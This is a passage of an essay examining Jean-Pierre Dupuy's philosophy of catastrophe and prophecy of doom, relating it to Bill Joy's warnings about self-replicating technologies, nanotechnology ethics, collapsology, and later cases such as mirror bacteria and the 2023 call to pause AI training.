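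But people can be surprised by a system and still control it. A genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions to a problem by variation and selection, may return an unexpected design, but its user can discard it. Even if the only way to predict a system is to run it, people can often run it somewhere closed before they release it. They lose control if the system's unexpected effects spread beyond the laboratory and become irreversible, and self-replication is the most obvious way this could happen. Dupuy gives a reason why people would knowingly build what they cannot predict, while Joy explains how it could then escape their control. Von Neumann's lecture dealt with both issues, since its subject was complexity and self-reproducing automata.

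### Technological dreams

In 2007 Dupuy went further and argued that dreams of new technologies affect the world whether or not the technologies are ever built. He thought writers on the ethics of nanotechnology were wrong to take such care to separate serious science from science fiction, because people dream science before they do it. He took an example from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, one immediate reaction was relief at a first step towards escape from "men's imprisonment to the earth". Arendt remarked that nobody had ever thought of the earth as a prison for human bodies before.

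A dream can have such effects by directing money and by changing how people see themselves. In his Poitiers lecture, Dupuy said that William Bainbridge, one of the two officials behind the NSF's convergence programme, was active in transhumanism, a movement to use technology to pass beyond the human species. Dupuy put the programme's federal funding at about $850 million a year. Kurzweil called death a problem to overcome, and Dupuy argued that people who see death only in this way lose the ability to make sense of it. This could happen even if treatments meant to overcome death never worked.

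The sociologist Francis Chateauraynaud had already objected to Dupuy's evidence. In *Nanosciences et technoprophéties* (Chateauraynaud, 2006), a study of more than 800 French texts, he observed that Dupuy relied on declarations, books and reports meant to win over scientists, politicians and investors, and had not assessed what laboratories were achieving. The criticism is awkward for Dupuy because he accuses scientists of exaggerating to get funds. His argument about dreams partly answers it, since promotional reports are the right place to look for dreams. But Dupuy had also claimed in 2002, in a passage that Chateauraynaud quotes, that these technologies would almost certainly exist in the near future, and promoters' promises cannot establish that.

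Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science in Darmstadt, criticizes what he calls speculative ethics. In *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (Nordmann, 2008), he writes that governments commission it because people keep hearing that everything will change and that they should prepare. Ethicists then look for freedom of choice within a future they have more or less accepted as inevitable. He suggests that they could instead ask how likely the changes are, or insist on a real choice about them. He prefers to study nanotechnology as something happening now, a kind of global expansion.

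Nordmann agrees with part of the dreams argument. Citing Dupuy, he mentions people who already curse their bodies because they were born too early for a merely hypothetical future. Ethicists can study this present effect of a dream without predicting anything. But Nordmann disagrees when Dupuy infers a catastrophe from the idea of nanotechnology itself. He accepts that nanotechnologists want to harness self-organisation, but says it is not at all clear that they will succeed. He is right to separate the ambition from its success, because an ambition can change people's minds and attract money without succeeding, but it cannot set off an uncontrollable process unless someone makes it work. The dream of assemblers may do harm even if assemblers are impossible, but it will not consume the biosphere, so the dreams argument does not support Joy's warning either.

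### Moratoria and continuous assessment

Dupuy's 2004 articles reject the general idea of relinquishment, though they don't discuss Joy's proposal for it. Dupuy writes that it would be naive to think a moratorium on research, or even regulation in the short term, is possible, since either would have to cover the whole world. He thinks the forces driving nanotechnology would easily overwhelm either one. As a recent example, he cites the ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organisation that proposed a moratorium on nanotechnology at the 2002 Johannesburg summit. The summit, he writes, "obviously" did not adopt it.

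This is a political judgement, and Joy had partly shared it. Dupuy had no more faith in scientists who regulate themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists drew up rules for genetic engineering. In 2004 Dupuy wrote that they had won a monopoly on regulating their field, but that the public then came to see every product of biotechnology as a monstrosity. In the Metanexus essay he says instead that their attempt collapsed within a few years because of technical momentum and commercial greed. These are different failures, and an international inspection system like the one Joy wanted might resist commercial pressure.

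According to Dupuy, the best people can hope for is to keep pace with nanotechnology, and if possible stay ahead of it, through impact studies and permanent monitoring that draw on as many disciplines as the research itself. He also wanted scientists to share responsibility for decisions with the rest of society, and to study the history and philosophy of science so that they could reflect on what they were doing. Joy's oath for scientists had a similar purpose, but it would also have required them to refuse certain work.

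Continuous assessment fits badly with Dupuy's own view of tipping points. If, as he argues, warnings come only when it is too late, monitoring research as it happens may record a disaster without preventing it. To prevent one, assessors would need the power to stop a line of work before the evidence was complete, which would be a small moratorium. Kurzweil's narrow relinquishments would be easier to combine with such a system than Joy's broad ones.

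In 2007 Dupuy retold a medieval Jewish tale that suggests another kind of restraint. The prophet Jeremiah makes an artificial man, who warns him that from now on nobody will know whether a stranger in the street was made by God or by Jeremiah. On the artificial man's advice, Jeremiah unmakes him and concludes that people should seek the knowledge needed to create a man but abstain from using it. Joy would have stopped before acquiring the knowledge, because he thought that with GNR the knowledge alone is enough to do the damage. Dupuy's own view of these technologies also makes Jeremiah's lesson hard to apply. He argues that with NBIC convergence, scientists will come to know nature by remaking it. If so, they cannot finish learning before they decide whether to build.

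## The dilemma of the prophet of doom and Dupuy's way out, up to 2026

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas asked what the living owe to the future in a technological age. He wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be the height of injustice to mock them afterwards because the worst did not happen. Dupuy's April 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* starts from this passage and draws the harsher conclusion that a prophet of doom has to be a false prophet to succeed. He publicly announces a future, and his announcement prevents it from happening.

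A warning of disaster looks mistaken if people heed it, because the disaster does not come, and is useless if they ignore it. Brown and Duguid had noticed the first case when they placed Joy among the "self-unfulfilling" prophets, but they found it reassuring. It worries Dupuy, who writes in "Rational Choice before the Apocalypse" that a catastrophe people have prevented goes on seeming impossible, so their efforts look useless in retrospect. The next warning will then be harder to believe.

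Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, calls this the Jonas paradox, after the philosopher and the biblical prophet Jonah, who is called Jonas in French. God sent Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh, and Jonah ran away. When he finally delivered the message, the city repented and God spared it, so his prophecy did not come true.

The easy way out is to make the warning conditional. Bison Futé, the French road-traffic service, announces traffic jams so that drivers will leave at another time. Dupuy explained in 2020 that the service describes what the roads would be like if drivers kept to their plans, so a clear road does not prove it wrong. He agrees that such warnings raise no logical problem. But a conditional warning presents the catastrophe as one possibility among several, and Dupuy thinks people do not believe in a catastrophe presented that way, even when they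 know the danger. His case for anything more elaborate depends on that psychological claim, for which he has little evidence.

### Projected time

Dupuy's more elaborate proposal is the doctrine of his 2002 book, enlightened doomsaying, a name he says he chose out of a taste for provocation. He asks people to imagine themselves after the catastrophe and to look back on it as both necessary and improbable. This requires a different picture of time. In the ordinary picture, which he calls "occurring time", the past is fixed and the future branches like a decision tree. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), he blames this belief in a branching future for the failure to prevent a climate catastrophe.

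In "projected time" the future is fixed too, and time forms a loop. People expect a certain future and react to it, and their reactions produce the future that comes. The expectation holds only at what mathematicians call a fixed point, where the reactions bring about the future people expected. Dupuy and Grinbaum contrast this with forecasting and the scenario method, neither of which accounts for the effect of publishing its results. Forecasting treats society as a physical system that the forecast does not affect, and the scenario method lays out several futures for someone to choose from.

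Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning as Pierre Massé conceived it. The economist Roger Guesnerie wrote that the planners wanted an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to trigger the actions that would bring it about. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the planners announce growth of *a* percent, companies decide how much to invest after hearing the figure, and actual growth comes out at

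F(*a*) = 2 + *a*/2.

If the planners announce 6% growth, actual growth is 5%, and if they announce 2%, it is 3%. Only an announcement of 4% comes true, because F(4) = 4. The planners have to find the figure that will still be correct after they publish it, which means solving F(*a*) = *a*.

Now suppose there are only two possible announcements, disaster and safety. An announced disaster frightens people into preventing it, and announced safety makes them careless:

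F(disaster) = safety

F(safety) = disaster

No announcement satisfies F(*a*) = *a*. Whether someone announces disaster or safety, the announcement turns out to be wrong because people listened to it. If people ignored an announcement of disaster, F(disaster) would equal disaster and the prophecy would come true, but it would do no good. Dupuy wants a prophecy that people heed and that still comes true.

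His own examples raise a doubt about whether this needs a new kind of time. In the 2010 essay he lists traffic forecasts, along with election polls and growth figures, among the everyday prophecies of projected time, but he also uses Bison Futé, a French traffic forecast, to illustrate the ordinary, branching kind of warning. A traffic forecast can be either, depending on whether the forecaster has allowed for drivers' reactions to it. The difference is then in how the forecaster calculates, and someone who believes in branching time can do the same calculation.

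### A catastrophe with a vanishing weight

Dupuy and Grinbaum answer with a procedure they call ongoing normative assessment. It reverses Guesnerie's formula: people should always have an image of the future that is catastrophic enough to be repulsive and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it. As the two-announcement example shows, a plain prediction of catastrophe would refute itself by triggering those actions, so they keep the catastrophe in the future with "some vanishing, but non-zero weight". In "Rational Choice before the Apocalypse", Dupuy makes the same change by adding "barring an accident" to the formula.

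The assessment has to be ongoing because each announcement changes the situation it describes. Dupuy and Grinbaum intend it as a regular habit for everyone from individual scientists to society at large. The image of the future must not be so hopeless that it paralyses people, and the announcement must come late enough to be believed and early enough for people to prevent the disaster. The assessment is normative because people must revise their standards of judgement as well as their predictions. Dupuy and Grinbaum say little about who would do this work or how anyone would settle a disagreement about the image.

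Their example of the method in use is Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police. In March 2004 he said that the police had stopped terrorist attacks, that some sort of attack would inevitably get through, and that "my job is to make sure that does not happen". Probability explains this remark just as well as the idea that he was living with an inevitable event he intended to prevent. If the police stop each plot with a probability of 95% and face 50 plots, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A commissioner can therefore expect an attack eventually and still try to stop every one. The police also carried on with the same job after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, whereas the catastrophes that concern Dupuy are singular, and nobody would survive the worst of them to continue the work of prevention.

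It is unclear what the weight measures. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that it is not the objective probability of the catastrophe and has nothing to do with frequency. Yet in "Rational Choice before the Apocalypse", presented in April 2005, Dupuy calls it a probability, ε. He writes that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it fails with probability ε, and that this no longer holds when ε is zero. He compares these probabilities to those of quantum mechanics. By 2020 he was again denying that anyone could assign a probability, since probabilities apply to alternatives and a necessary future has none. He also declined to press the quantum analogy because he thought it would raise too many problems.

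Treating the weight as an ordinary number, purely for illustration, shows how much the proposal asks of people. Let *w* be the announced weight of the catastrophe, between 0 and 1, and let the weight that results be

F(*w*) = 1 − *kw*,

or zero if this is negative. The number *k* measures how strongly people react. The announcement holds when *w* = 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, that gives ½, which is no better than a coin toss. If *k* is 99, it gives 1/100. Stronger reactions bring the weight closer to zero, but an announced weight of exactly zero never holds, because complete reassurance still leads to disaster. This reproduces Dupuy's point about ε without any quantum mechanics. It also shows that a tiny weight holds only if people respond to the faintest prospect of catastrophe with almost complete prevention. Dupuy began from the observation that they fail to respond even when they know it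 is coming.

### Can an inevitable event fail to occur?

The obvious objection is that if a catastrophe does not occur, it was never inevitable. Dupuy and Grinbaum invite this objection by writing both that the catastrophe is "altogether inevitable" and that it will not occur if people apply the method correctly. Dupuy himself calls the apparent defect "self-contradiction".

Projected time makes the problem worse. The Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus argued that three plausible claims cannot all be true: the past is fixed, the impossible does not follow from the possible, and some possible things never happen. In projected time the third claim is false, so whatever never happens was impossible all along. If people completely prevented a catastrophe, it would therefore have been impossible, and they would have had no reason to prevent it.

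Part of Dupuy's reply is that an event becomes necessary only once it has happened. Before the French presidential election of 1995, a polling institute declared that if Édouard Balladur won, people would be able to say the result had been settled in advance. Balladur lost, so the result had not been settled in advance. Dupuy thinks catastrophes work the same way. Until one happens, it may still not happen, but once it has happened, it will always have been necessary. This is consistent, but it weakens the deterrent, because people deciding whether to act do not yet face anything inevitable.

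He relies more on the remaining accident. He argues that the future contains both the catastrophe, as an accident, and its absence, and that these are not two branches. In 2020 he compared this to a court that publishes a minority opinion beside its judgment. The dissent contradicts the judgment but is still part of it, and a prophecy of doom should likewise appear in the background of an announcement that people will escape. This is sensible advice about how to word a warning. The comparison gives less support to his claim about the future, because a court can publish two contradictory opinions, but by any given date a nuclear war has either happened or not.

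Dupuy's best case is nuclear deterrence. A threat that never fails gradually stops frightening anyone. Criminal law avoids this because some people offend and are punished, but even one failure of nuclear deterrence would be too many. Dupuy suggests that near misses keep the nuclear threat frightening, as punishments do for criminal law. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded from the close calls of the Cold War that "We lucked out". Dupuy answers that the close calls themselves protected people from complacency. He recalls his shock that his daughter had flown from Rio to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared at sea. He suggests that he might not have felt the same fear if she had flown a year earlier.

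The psychology is convincing, but a near miss frightens only the people who hear about it. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. We also can't tell from the record whether Dupuy's explanation or McNamara's is right, because there would be the same close calls if the world had merely been lucky.

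In the 2010 essay, Dupuy concludes that people should believe in fate exactly as they believe in a fiction. That removes the contradiction, since nobody has to think that the catastrophe will really happen. But people do not usually act on fiction. A cinema audience that sees a murder on the screen, for example, does not call the police. Dupuy had earlier, with Grinbaum, described beliefs as convictions on which people act, and believing in a fiction does not usually meet that description.

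### The dispute with the collapsologists

In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How Everything Can Collapse") and coined the term "collapsology" for the study of the coming breakdown of industrial civilisation. The movement drew on Dupuy and won a large audience in France. In the 2020 article Dupuy calls its cause just but its thinking seriously deficient.

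Dupuy quotes Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, who wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could alter its course only marginally. According to Dupuy, collapsologists like Cochet announce a fate that does not depend on what anyone does. They overlook their own influence on public opinion, which could help to avert the disaster, and so they add to the panic. He compares them to the blissful optimists, who expect humanity to muddle through as it always has. Both groups give people a reason to do nothing. He cites the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain war will come help to bring it about, and that people who are certain of peace grow careless and lead others into war. Jaspers recommended never forgetting the danger for a moment, which a person can do without treating the future as fixed.

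Dupuy also accuses some collapsologists of confusing what is certain with what is necessary. Certainty concerns what people know, while a necessary event cannot fail to happen. The millionth digit of π, for example, could not be any other digit, but few people know which digit it is. Some collapsologists credited Dupuy with the idea that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to regard it as certain, an idea he calls absurd. In his version, the catastrophe is necessary but indeterminate, so nobody can be certain of it.

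The distinction is sound, but Dupuy encouraged the confusion by calling the impossible certain in the subtitle of his 2002 book. His evidence also fits Cochet better than Servigne and Stevens, who claim in their title only that everything can collapse. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that Dupuy's dispute with Servigne and Stevens is largely unfounded because each side misunderstood the other. Dupuy offers no evidence that readers of the collapsologists do less than other people.

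### What Joy's essay would need

Dupuy does not apply these conditions to Joy's essay, which meets some of them. Joy had the standing to be credible, and extinction is a repulsive prospect. But apart from its title, the essay is an ordinary conditional warning that GNR could end the species and that relinquishment might prevent this.

To satisfy Dupuy, Joy would have had to announce a future that already took his readers' response into account. He might have written that humanity will always be able to make artificial plagues and, barring an accident, will contain them through constant effort. People could believe this, act on it and find that it came true. Announcing this future would also have changed Joy's remedy, because relinquishment aims to remove the danger and, according to Dupuy's theory, people who feel safe grow careless.

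Someone would then have had to keep the image up to date. French planners had a state office and regular consultations for this, while Joy had a magazine article and a second book that he held back. In 2005 he turned towards narrower limits and a large defence programme, which was the right kind of revision, but no institution took it up.

The hardest condition to meet is that everyone who could cause the disaster must want to avoid it. Nuclear deterrence had to frighten only a handful of governments. Joy feared small groups and individuals, and a vivid picture of an engineered plague might attract the few who want one. In Dupuy's loop, society reacts to an announcement as a single body. But even if the announcement deters almost everyone, prevention can still fail if one capable person is not deterred.

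### Artificial intelligence and two later cases

Dupuy's history of cybernetics, published in English as *The Mechanization of the Mind*, also covers the foundations of artificial intelligence, according to his Stanford University profile. The 2020 article comes closer to present-day computing when it discusses Philip K. Dick's story "Minority Report", in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Dupuy notes that several cities now use predictive policing. The same dilemma arises there, since an arrest that prevents a crime also removes the proof that the prediction was right. The article does not mention Joy.

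One later case bears on Dupuy's 2004 view that a moratorium on research is unrealistic. In December 2024, 38 scientists, writing in *Science*, urged colleagues not to create mirror-image bacteria, whose reversed molecules might let them escape immune defences. These would be self-replicating organisms of the kind Joy feared, and the warning was conditional. Some of the signatories had been working towards such cells and gave up. Their restraint counts against Dupuy's view, though it was fairly easy, because nobody could yet build the bacteria and no industry depended on them.

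AI companies had more to lose from a pause. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The leading laboratories carried on, and governments did not step in. This supports Dupuy's doubts about a halt that competitors would have to observe together, though it does not show that a single company would never pause on its own.
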